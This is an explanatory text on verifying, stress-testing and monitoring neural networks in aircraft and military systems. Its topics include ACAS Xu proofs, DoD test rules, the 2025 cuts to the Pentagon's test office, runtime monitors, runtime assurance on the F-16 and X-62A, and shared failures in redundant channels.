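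Even correct proofs cover only the properties someone thought to write. Christensen and colleagues point out that proving selected properties doesn't show that a network agrees with the whole table. They describe earlier work that came closer by dividing part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and comparing the advisories the network could give in each box with those in the table. This method also covers the space between the table's grid points, but the earlier researchers had to fix both aircraft's speeds and set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero.

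### From one advisory to two aircraft

Property 3 holds on all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues checked, but it describes a situation in which no advisory can help much. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, an immediate turn at 3 degrees per second moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways. Keeping the aircraft apart depends on the advisories in the preceding seconds, which property 3 doesn't cover.

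Advisories that are each reasonable can also add up to a bad manoeuvre. If an intruder is straight ahead, turning left and turning right may both be safe, but a network that switches between the two every second keeps the drone flying almost straight.

Checking the network's output by itself is open-loop verification. Closed-loop analysis adds the motion of the aircraft and repeats four steps:

1. Start with a set of possible encounters, such as every one with the intruder 10,000 to 10,500 feet ahead and closing at 700 to 800 feet per second.
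2. Work out every advisory the network could give anywhere in that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft could be one second later. In this example, the distance is now between 9,200 and 9,800 feet.
4. Check whether the new set includes a collision, then repeat from step 2.

If no set includes a collision before the encounter ends, no starting point in the first set leads to a collision. If a set does include one, the danger may be real, or the set may just be too loose and include positions the aircraft could never reach.

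The sets tend to grow. After ten seconds the distance in this example could be anything from 2,000 to 3,500 feet, a range three times as wide as at the start. If all five advisories were possible at every step, a program would have to follow almost 10 million sequences of ten advisories. Programs merge similar sets to keep the work manageable, but merging adds combinations that can't occur, as happened with the bound of 2.5 in the two-unit network.

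Another approach is to look for a safe region that the aircraft can never leave. The region must contain no collisions, and any step that starts in it under the network's control must also end in it. Proving both facts shows that an aircraft starting in the region will avoid collisions for any number of steps. In the 2026 competition, one group of 12 queries concerned properties of this kind in simple control tasks with two to six variables. The best programs resolved all 12, proving six and refuting six.

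Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have proved closed-loop properties for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. The original HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so a proof for it doesn't cover the full range of ACAS Xu encounters. Christensen and colleagues also cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance in which no method could both settle every query and handle large problems.

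A closed-loop proof also depends on a model of the world, with assumptions about how quickly the drone responds, how accurate its sensors are and what the intruder does. Another group of competition queries concerned the stability of a small drone. The designers of these queries had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a network trained to approximate them, because this made the problem easier to verify. The best programs proved 68 of the 80 queries and refuted 12, but those proofs apply to the real drone only if it is also shown to move closely enough like the approximation.

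### Why proofs about images cover so little

The inputs of ACAS Xu have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "an intruder directly ahead" as a few inequalities. A runway has no such definition in pixels, so researchers start from an image with a known label and prove that small changes to it do not alter the answer. If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the original image and x′ᵢ its brightness in the changed one, the usual condition is:

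|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

On the common scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 1 allows each pixel to become one step lighter or darker. This is called local robustness because the proof covers only images within ε of one original image.

Raising ε doesn't turn this into a proof about haze or glare. Suppose the runway in an image has a brightness of 180 and the grass around it 120. With an ε of 30, both can become 150, leaving a plain grey image in which no detector could be expected to find the runway. The property therefore fails however good the network is. Real haze may change pixels by more than 30 steps, but in a pattern that leaves some contrast, and the condition above can't express that pattern.

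The competition's closest match to a runway detector is a simplified version of YOLO, a common object detector, that takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The programs had to check whether at least one box would still identify the same object with enough confidence after small changes to the image. The best program proved this in 66 of 72 cases, and no program settled the other six. A landing aid would also need a requirement for how closely the box fits the object, which this test did not include.

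Networks with good test scores can still fail such checks. One group of queries used three compact traffic-sign networks, which correctly classified 82 to 96% of German test images. The researchers allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps. The best program found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and no program proved any of the queries.

Special training makes networks easier to verify, but they become less accurate as the training covers larger changes to the input. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. When trained for changes of up to 2 steps, it classified 84% of test images correctly, and a program could prove robustness for 66%. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8 steps, it classified 57% correctly, and robustness could be proved for 35%.

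Some researchers describe the disturbance as a physical change. In one group of queries, a camera moves in an indoor scene, and the best programs proved 93 of 100 cases. However, the camera moved only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned a few ten-thousandths of a degree, whereas an aircraft on approach moves several metres between one image and the next.

A more ambitious method uses a second network that generates images from a few numbers. For an aircraft taxiing under camera control, the four inputs are its distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Joining the image generator to the controller gives a single network that takes these inputs and is about as manageable to verify as ACAS Xu. Programs settled all 60 queries about whether the controller's output stayed close to a simpler formula, and proved that it did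 in 59. These proofs cover every image the generator can produce for those inputs, but they don't apply to a wet taxiway at night if the generator never produces one.

### Stress tests with realistic disturbances

A stress test exposes the network to disturbances that resemble real ones, but doesn't cover every possible input. Testers usually start with labelled images and degrade them in steps, for example by averaging neighbouring pixels to imitate blur, or by brightening an area around the sun until the details vanish. If the disturbance doesn't move the runway in the image, the original label is still correct, so a thousand images can produce many thousands of tests.

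Testers should base the strength of each disturbance on physical conditions. The camera in the earlier example has about 33 pixels per degree. If the aircraft's nose swings sideways at 5 degrees per second and the exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the image smears by about 1.7 pixels. At dusk the camera might need an exposure of a twentieth of a second, which increases the smear to about 8 pixels. A runway 30 metres wide is only about 10 pixels across from 5 kilometres away. Testers who add only mild blur to bright daytime images would miss this combination of low light and heavy blur.

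Sensor faults need tests of the complete system as well as the network. If a camera freezes, it keeps sending its last good image, and the detector keeps drawing an accurate, high-confidence box on it. After two seconds at 75 metres per second, the aircraft has travelled 150 metres, so the box no longer matches the real view from the aircraft. Only checking the image's time stamp would reveal the fault. Testers should also try dead pixels, wrong exposure and images that arrive late or out of order. For ACAS Xu, the equivalent tests add errors to the measured distance, direction and speed, or hold one of them constant while the encounter continues.

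Rare scenes are harder to produce by altering an existing picture. A taxiway that looks like a runway, a half-cleared layer of snow or a row of construction lights requires a real recording or a detailed simulation. Testers can list such scenes from accident reports and pilots' experience, then combine them with the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). They should report results separately for each type and strength of disturbance, since a single average would hide the fact that a detector handles blur well but fails whenever the sun is low.

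### Searching for failures in simulation

Random simulation finds rare failures slowly. If one simulated landing in 100,000 goes wrong, testers need on average 100,000 runs to see the first. A guided search measures how close each run came to failing and uses that to choose the next conditions to test. For a landing, the measure could be the distance between the wheels and the runway edge at touchdown. If that distance is 12 metres with the sun high and 7 metres with it low, the search tries an even lower sun, then adds crosswind or rain, and keeps the changes that reduce the margin. Engineers can then replay the specific conditions it finds. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* used this general approach to find the failed landings described earlier.

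A search can also miss failures that exist, and the ACAS Xu results give a rough idea of how often. The best programs found 47 real violations there. SobolBox, which combines sampling with optimisation, found 42, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that repeatedly adjusts the input to bring the network closer to a violation, found 38. On another set of queries, where the designers had hidden the violations on purpose, the strongest program found 45 and SuperSimple found none. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs and run almost instantly. A simulated landing has many more variables and takes much longer to run, so a search that finds nothing there is weaker evidence that no failure exists.

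A guided search can't provide a failure rate either, because it chooses runs that lie close to failure. Fifty failures in 1,000 runs could come from conditions that pilots meet every week or once in a century. The zero-failure bound also doesn't apply when a guided search finds no failures, because the runs are neither independent nor typical of service.

Testers can estimate the overall failure rate if they sample randomly within each condition and know how common each condition is. For example, if low sun affects 2% of approaches, 300 independent approaches in low sun without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1% in that condition. Low sun then adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Sampling randomly from all approaches would take about 15,000 approaches to include 300 in low sun. The smaller test relies on the 2% figure being right and on simulated glare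 affecting the network as real glare does. Testers can check the simulated glare by flying in some of the same conditions and comparing the network's errors with those in simulation.

Opponents also search for failures by manipulating what the sensor sees. A local robustness proof covers both deliberate and accidental changes to an image, but only within the tiny range it states, and netting or a decoy changes the image far more than that. Passing a stress test shows only that a target-recognition aid resists the kinds and strengths of disturbance the testers tried. To find out what a determined opponent would try, testers need field trials in which people play that role.

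## Testing military systems in realistic conditions

A target-recognition aid that scores well on stored images may fail when a tired operator uses it in a moving vehicle against an enemy who hides tanks under netting. The US military therefore tests AI-enabled systems in stages, starting with the model alone and ending with the whole system, used by soldiers in conditions close to combat. An independent office is supposed to check the final stage, but the Pentagon cut most of that office's civilian posts in 2025.

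### From the model to the field

Testers first run the trained model on stored data and count its errors. Engineers then install it in the weapon or vehicle, connect the real sensor and display, and test everything together.

The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, distinguishes developmental testing, which checks that a system can meet its design requirements, from operational testing, which checks that it does what the military needs in the field. For example, a vehicle-recognition aid might be required to label 90% of vehicles correctly within one second at 3 kilometres. It could achieve this on a test range and still be useless to a crew who can't read its display in bright sun, or who get so many false alarms that they switch it off.

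The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams, says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Developers also change these components often, so a test result may describe a version that is no longer in use. The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early and help write testable requirements. It also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which include the proofs described in the previous section.

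A drawback of involving testers early is that, after helping to shape a system for several years, they may be reluctant to report that it doesn't work. This is a good reason to have other people run the final tests, using data the developer has never seen.

### What the manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

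The manual divides the data into four sets. The training and validation sets have the same roles as in civil aviation. Developers and testers share a test set so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers also keep an independent test set that the developer never sees. This set must represent real operations, and it should contain unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs.

The independent set must have "no common instance" with the others. This wording, like EASA's, still allows near-identical images from one video to appear in different sets. However, the manual also suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data, which would expose near-duplicates if testers do it.

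The manual's other main requirements cover the system in use:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Collect evidence across the full range of conditions, including those that may push the system outside its limits |
| Installed system | Test the model together with its hardware, other software and users, and check the effects of compressing it for a smaller computer |
| People | Assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly |
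| Adversaries | Include attacks that corrupt the model's data, deceive it or probe it for information |
| Changes after fielding | Detect drift promptly, and decide in advance what will trigger new tests |

None of these requirements sets a passing score. Testers could find that users notice only 40% of the aid's unexpected errors, report that figure and still comply. A single manual could hardly set one passing score for every kind of military AI, but the lack of one gives a lot of influence to whoever writes and approves each test plan.

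### A test plan for the target-recognition aid

Suppose testers want to know how often a drone operator with the aid finds enemy vehicles. In each trial, a vehicle takes up a new position and the operator searches for it. The testers list the conditions that could matter:

| Factor | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Range | 1, 2 or 3 km |
| Terrain | Open ground, woodland or town |
| Weather | Clear, haze or rain |
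| Camouflage | None, netting, or netting with decoys nearby |
| Time of day | Day, dusk or night |
| Operator load | One video feed or four |

These make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 combinations. Adding season, viewing angle and vehicle type, with three levels each, would raise the total to 13,122. Under the zero-failure bound, showing a miss rate of at most 5% takes 60 trials without a miss. Running 60 trials for each of the 486 combinations would mean 29,160 trials, or two years at 40 a day.

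A designed experiment uses a small set of combinations, chosen so that testers can still separate each factor's effect from those of the others. For a first test, they might work only in daylight and keep two levels of each remaining factor, one easy and one hard. The hard levels are 3 kilometres, woodland, haze, netting and four video feeds. Five factors with two levels each make 32 combinations.

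Testers can halve this number with a simple rule. They write each easy level as −1 and each hard level as +1, run all 16 combinations of the first four factors, and calculate the operator's load from them:

load = range × terrain × weather × camouflage

For example, long range (+1), woodland (+1), clear weather (−1) and no netting (−1) multiply to +1, so the operator watches four feeds in that condition. Across the 16 conditions, each level of a factor appears eight times, and each pairing of levels from two factors appears four times.

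With 20 trials in each condition, the test takes 320 trials and eight days. Testers can measure the effect of netting by comparing 160 trials with it and 160 without, with the other factors balanced between the two groups. If they started with easy conditions and made one factor hard at a time, the same 320 trials would cover six conditions, with about 53 trials each. They could compare only 53 trials with netting against 53 without, and they would not test netting in haze.

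Testers should also randomise the order of the trials as far as they can, because if all the hard conditions came last, the operators' growing experience would hide some of the difficulty. They can't schedule haze, but they can spread the haze trials over several days so that one operator's bad day isn't mistaken for an effect of the weather.

Each condition also needs trials with civilian vehicles, which doubles the total to 640. Testers should report wrong "target" labels separately from missed vehicles. They should also record the aid's label separately from the operator's final decision, because a good result could otherwise come from an excellent operator who ignores a poor aid.

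### How an average can hide a weak condition

Suppose the requirement is to find 90% of enemy vehicles, and the 320 trials produce these invented results:

| Trials counted | Number of trials | Vehicles found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 320 | 293 | 92% |
| With netting | 160 | 137 | 86% |
| With netting and haze | 80 | 59 | 74% |
| With netting, haze and long range | 40 | 20 | 50% |

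The system passes on average, but its users miss half the vehicles when netting, haze and long range coincide. Results from 40 trials are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 65%, but even 65% is far below the requirement.

Because the testers ran only 16 of the 32 possible combinations, netting, haze and long range occur together in just two conditions, woodland with four video feeds and open ground with one. The testers haven't tried all three together in woodland with one feed or on open ground with four, so they don't know whether the weakness also appears there. If the test schedule leaves time, another 20 trials in each of those conditions would give them a first answer, with far fewer trials in total than running all 32 combinations from the start.

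If an enemy learned about the weak combination and exploited it, the 92% would be badly misleading.

A designed experiment also covers only the factors testers thought to include. They therefore need an opposing team that can choose its own tricks, such as parking a tank against a barn or covering its hot engine. Like a guided search in simulation, these trials can't provide a failure rate, but testers can add any trick that works as a factor in the next designed experiment.

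After a failure like this one, the developer would probably retrain the network on more images of vehicles under netting. Testers should then repeat all 16 conditions, including those the old version passed. If the developer has learned which images in the independent test set caused errors, testers also need new images for that set. The Department of Defense manual calls for the set to grow over time, but this solves the problem only if later scores rely on the new images.

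### What the published results show

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews the military services' test plans, and it reports to Congress and the defence secretary. DOT&E assessed the testing of 26 systems in the year to September 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It judged the testing adequate for 16, partially adequate for six and inadequate for four. Reasons for the lower ratings included tests on versions that differed from the fielded system, poor simulations and too little data.

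Where it had enough evidence, DOT&E also judged whether the systems were effective (able to carry out their missions), suitable (reliable and safe enough to use) and survivable (able to withstand attack, including cyberattack).

| Judgement | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

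The fall in the share of systems found effective, from 53% to 36%, may mean very little. With only 11 systems, chance alone would produce a share this low or lower about one time in five. The figures are better evidence that operational tests often find serious problems, since about half the systems in the earlier period fell short on effectiveness and about half on suitability.

These totals combine all kinds of systems, so they don't provide an error rate for AI-enabled ones. The Air Force targeting experiment described earlier doesn't provide one either, because the published account omits the sample size and the separate results for each condition.

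Test ranges also lack some of the equipment that realistic trials need. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, DOT&E asks for enough movable copies of enemy air-defence vehicles, fitted with the camouflage and decoys that real crews use. A recognition aid tested only on uncamouflaged American trucks has not really had an operational test. DOT&E adds that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in data analytics and software integration. Four months before the staff cuts, Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that testers already lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI.

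### What the public can't see

Some secrecy about test results is reasonable, because the last row of the invented table would show an enemy how to hide a tank. Classification therefore tends to remove the results for individual conditions, which outsiders would need to check whether a good average hides a weak spot.

In July 2026, the Pentagon went further and took down the links to 25 years of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports. People now officially need a military access card to read them. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine facts scattered across the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*.

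That risk is real, but removing the links does little to reduce it. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, found that anyone who knew the reports' web addresses could still open them on the department's website in mid-August, and it has published its own archive. Foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to copy them. POGO also points out that federal law requires an unclassified version of the annual report and requires the department to post its reports to Congress online.

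The department could publish useful information about an AI-enabled system without helping an enemy much. It could state how many conditions the testers tried, how many trials they ran in each, and whether the system met its requirement in the worst one, without naming that condition.

### The 2025 cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian posts to 30 and end its contractor support within a week. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

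The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). By January 2026, the number of authorised posts had recovered to 45, but unevenly. The cyber team had nine posts, compared with ten before the cuts. The land warfare team, which would probably oversee an aid for finding tanks, had gone from 19 posts to four and recovered only to five.

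The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reasons for removal included finished tests, cancelled programmes, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary. But the staff shrank faster than the list, so the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two before the cuts to almost four by January 2026.

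The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They believed this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These staff had just seen colleagues lose their jobs, and they may overstate the damage. GAO's summary of *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also reports problems that are harder to dismiss. Stopping a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

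Fast-track programmes are a particular concern because DOT&E reviews and approves test plans only for programmes on its oversight list. In February 2026, that list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that cites GAO's briefing slides. The manual's rules for AI apply to the others too, but a service can write a weak test plan for an AI-enabled weapon, pass its own test and field the weapon without DOT&E's independent check.

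### Duplication and speed

The Department of Defense justified the cuts in its memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), arguing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Some former officials see promise in the reorganisation because many other layers of testing already exist, according to the magazine article *Test subject*.

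This argument has some merit, because contractors test their own products and the services run both developmental and operational tests. DOT&E itself wants to combine more of these tests and reuse their data. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes.

A second review is redundant only if the reviewers rarely find anything. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged the testing of ten out of 26 systems to be less than fully adequate, after the services had already planned and run those tests. Testing a different version from the one that troops will receive is clearly an error, even if an office that checks other people's work has some interest in finding faults.

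The argument for speed is stronger. Soldiers also die waiting for equipment, and an aid that finds 92% of vehicles this year may save more of them than one that finds 97% in five years. Military Times reports that Hegseth made this case in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

However, this trade works only if commanders know what risk they are accepting. If they know that the aid misses half the vehicles under netting at long range in haze, they can field it immediately and tell crews to search by other means in those conditions. Without that warning, crews will trust the aid when it is least reliable. Documenting the weakness doesn't have to delay delivery, because the warning can go out with the equipment.

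The cuts also show little sign so far of speeding up delivery. The average time to deliver a new capability rose to more than 12 years in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). One year is too short for a change in oversight to affect such long programmes, so the figure doesn't prove that the policy has failed. The claimed savings are also hard to check, because the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren states that by May 2026 the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

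GAO did not confirm any case in which a faulty system had reached troops because of the staff cuts at DOT&E. This finding is only mildly reassuring because it came soon after the cuts, and the main worry is that faults will go unrecorded now that DOT&E has far fewer people to record them.

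## Limiting the harm when the model is wrong

Testing never finds every error in a trained model, so designers also add parts that catch wrong outputs in service or limit the damage. A runtime monitor can reject a suspect output, a trusted backup can take over the controls, and a second channel can supply another answer. Each of these protects less if it tends to fail in the same circumstances as the model.

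### Three kinds of runtime monitor

Dario and colleagues sort runtime monitors by what they check. An operating-conditions monitor compares sensor readings with the operational design domain (ODD). For instance, it rejects a camera image if satellite navigation shows the aircraft is outside the permitted approach path. An unfamiliar-input monitor compares each image with the training images. Dario and colleagues built one that measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the number of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

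Both of these monitors can run before the detector does. A model-behaviour monitor runs afterwards and checks for signs that the network has made a mistake. Dario and colleagues recorded the ranges of values in the network's last layer when it detected runways correctly in training, and their monitor rejects detections whose values fall outside those ranges. Other monitors of this kind reject detections that have low confidence scores, or in which the runway disappears from one image to the next.

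A small detector trained on 6,410 simulated images of 22 runways made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated test images of 79 other runways. An error meant that the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was below 0.7. The table gives each result as a share of all the test images.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good outputs rejected |
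|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the three monitors caught almost half of the detector's errors, and each mostly caught different ones. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors, only slightly better than with no monitor.

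The model-behaviour monitor was the most selective. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with about 22% for each of the others. This comparison somewhat understates the performance of the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to reject every image from outside the ODD, even those the detector gets right.

The unfamiliar-input monitor caught many more errors when the researchers degraded the images. With heavy noise, the detector failed on 82% of images. The monitor rejected all of these, but also all the good outputs. With a medium level of frosted blur, the monitor caught only about one error in six, probably because this blur left the four measured properties looking normal. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

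### What a monitor costs

Suppose a much better detector errs on 20 of 10,000 approaches. Its monitor catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 1% of the good outputs.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 2 | 18 |
| Good outputs | About 9,880 | About 100 |

The monitor cuts the rate of undetected errors from 0.2% to 0.02%, but about 85% of its rejections are false alarms because good outputs far outnumber errors.

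The value of this monitor depends on what happens after a rejection. If crews abandon the landing and go around for another attempt, they will make 118 go-arounds to avoid 18 errors. The monitor then reduces total harm only if a go-around is less than about 15% (18/118) as harmful as an undetected error. A landing aid should easily meet this condition when the aircraft has enough fuel and the autopilot would otherwise follow a wrong box towards the ground.

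Designers also need to specify whether the 1% applies to approaches or images. If the monitor rejected 1% of good images at random, an approach with 600 images would almost certainly include at least one false rejection. Requiring ten rejections in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but at ten images a second the aircraft would fly another 75 metres before the system reacted.

### Runtime assurance

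A monitor that rejects an output still leaves the question of what should control the aircraft next. Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller with a simpler, trusted backup. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions. One common version works like this:

1. The complex controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes a command.
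2. A monitor predicts where the aircraft would go if it followed this command briefly and the backup then took over.
3. If the backup could still keep the aircraft within the safety limit, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, a switch gives control to the backup, which flies a simple manoeuvre such as a level turn.
5. The complex controller takes over again when a stated condition holds, such as the aircraft being on a clear course.

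The switch to the backup has to happen before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. The distance needed to stop is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate. For example, a drone flying towards a boundary at 20 metres per second, and braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres. If the backup takes half a second to respond, the drone travels another 10 metres, so the switch must happen at least 50 metres from the boundary. At 10 metres per second, the same drone needs only 15 metres.

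This design is attractive for AI because the safety guarantee covers any command the network might give. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but they can retrain the network without repeating that work. The guarantee still depends on correct sensor readings and an accurate model of how the aircraft moves. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers also need some confidence in the complex controller.

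Runtime assurance works well when the monitor can measure the danger without the network, as with a drone's distance from a boundary. It is much harder to apply to a runway detector, because the network supplies the position that the monitor would need. If the detector finds the wrong runway and the monitor uses that position, the monitor will let the approach continue. Satellite navigation could provide a separate check, but Daedalean's landing system, for example, is meant to work without it.

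### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots and involves no machine learning. It takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. As Skoog explains in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, the system reads the terrain ahead from a stored map and keeps the highest point in each band of distance. It also predicts the aircraft's recovery path, allowing for a short delay, a roll to level wings, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. It starts the recovery at the last moment that would still let the aircraft clear the ground.

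In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Counts of such rescues differ slightly. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The sources probably counted at different times, and some left out the F-22. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 deaths occur in crashes where a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The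 rescues are good evidence that the system saves lives, but measuring its success rate would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

The design's first priority was to do no harm, its second was not to interfere with the pilot's mission, and its third was to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so.

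A hypothetical system that can stop 99% of crashes prevents only about half of them if pilots leave it on for half their flights. One that can stop 90% prevents 88% if it stays on for 98% of flights.

To decide what counts as a needless recovery, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exceptions reduce its protection but stop it from causing accidents.

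Testers approached the 1.5-second limit gradually. They simulated every run first and began flying with at least four seconds to spare, then cut the margin to three seconds, two and 1.5. Skoog reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight over 22 years of development, which is far more testing than most AI controllers have had.

### AI at the controls of the X-62A

The US Air Force has also let AI fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The first AI flights took place in December 2022, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the programme. In September 2023, the aircraft fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and then tried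 nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they were about 1.1 seconds apart. A safety pilot could hardly notice and correct a mistake in that time, so the aircraft also needed automatic protection. One safety pilot told The Air Current that the team left the X-62A's existing "safety trips" in place, and that no test was riskier than normal F-16 flying.

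The X-62A always carries a safety pilot, and FlightGlobal, citing DARPA, reports that the safety pilots did not have to intervene in the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the automatic trips could act without the pilots, so the AI may not have stayed within every limit by itself. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights did not all test the same system.

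In September 2024, the X-62A tested a newer form of runtime assurance called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The value of λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second, and the backup commands a roll away from it at 20. The aircraft rolls towards the area at 10 degrees per second when λ is 0.5, and away from it at 8 when λ is 0.8.

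A human pilot flew all 14 tests and tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to fly below 18,700 feet and above 22,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between those limits. It also stayed out of the forbidden airspace. The measured g-force went slightly over its limit of 4 g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model predicted. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as the pilot and the backup pushed in opposite directions.

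Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to work with AI too, and its calculations don't depend on who gives the command. But even if the tests were independent and typical of service, 14 without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 19%. The model also leaves out wind, and an AI might give sequences of commands that no test pilot would try.

### Redundancy and shared failures

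Aircraft designers often use two or more channels for an important function, so that one can take over or raise a warning if another fails. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. If 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, the probability of a joint failure is:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

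This is about 51 in a million, or roughly fifty times worse. Shared causes account for almost all of it, so a third channel with the same weakness would still leave about 50 joint failures in a million. Designers would have to cut the shared portion from 5% to 0.1% to bring the figure for two channels down to two in a million.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, which Butler and Finelli cited, shows how shared failures arise. Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The researchers ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. The programmers had tended to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs.

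An experiment with student programs for a single task can't show how often avionics programs would fail together, and using several versions can still reduce risk. But the result is a strong reason not to multiply failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent. Neural networks call for even more caution because developers often train them on the same images. If none of those images show rain at night, two networks with different designs may both fail to detect a runway in those conditions.

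Developers can check whether two detectors share errors by comparing their results on the same test set. Suppose each detector misses the runway in 200 of 10,000 images. If the errors were independent, both detectors would miss it in about four of the same images. If both miss it in 60, then 30% of each detector's errors are shared, and the second detector adds much less protection than its own error rate suggests.

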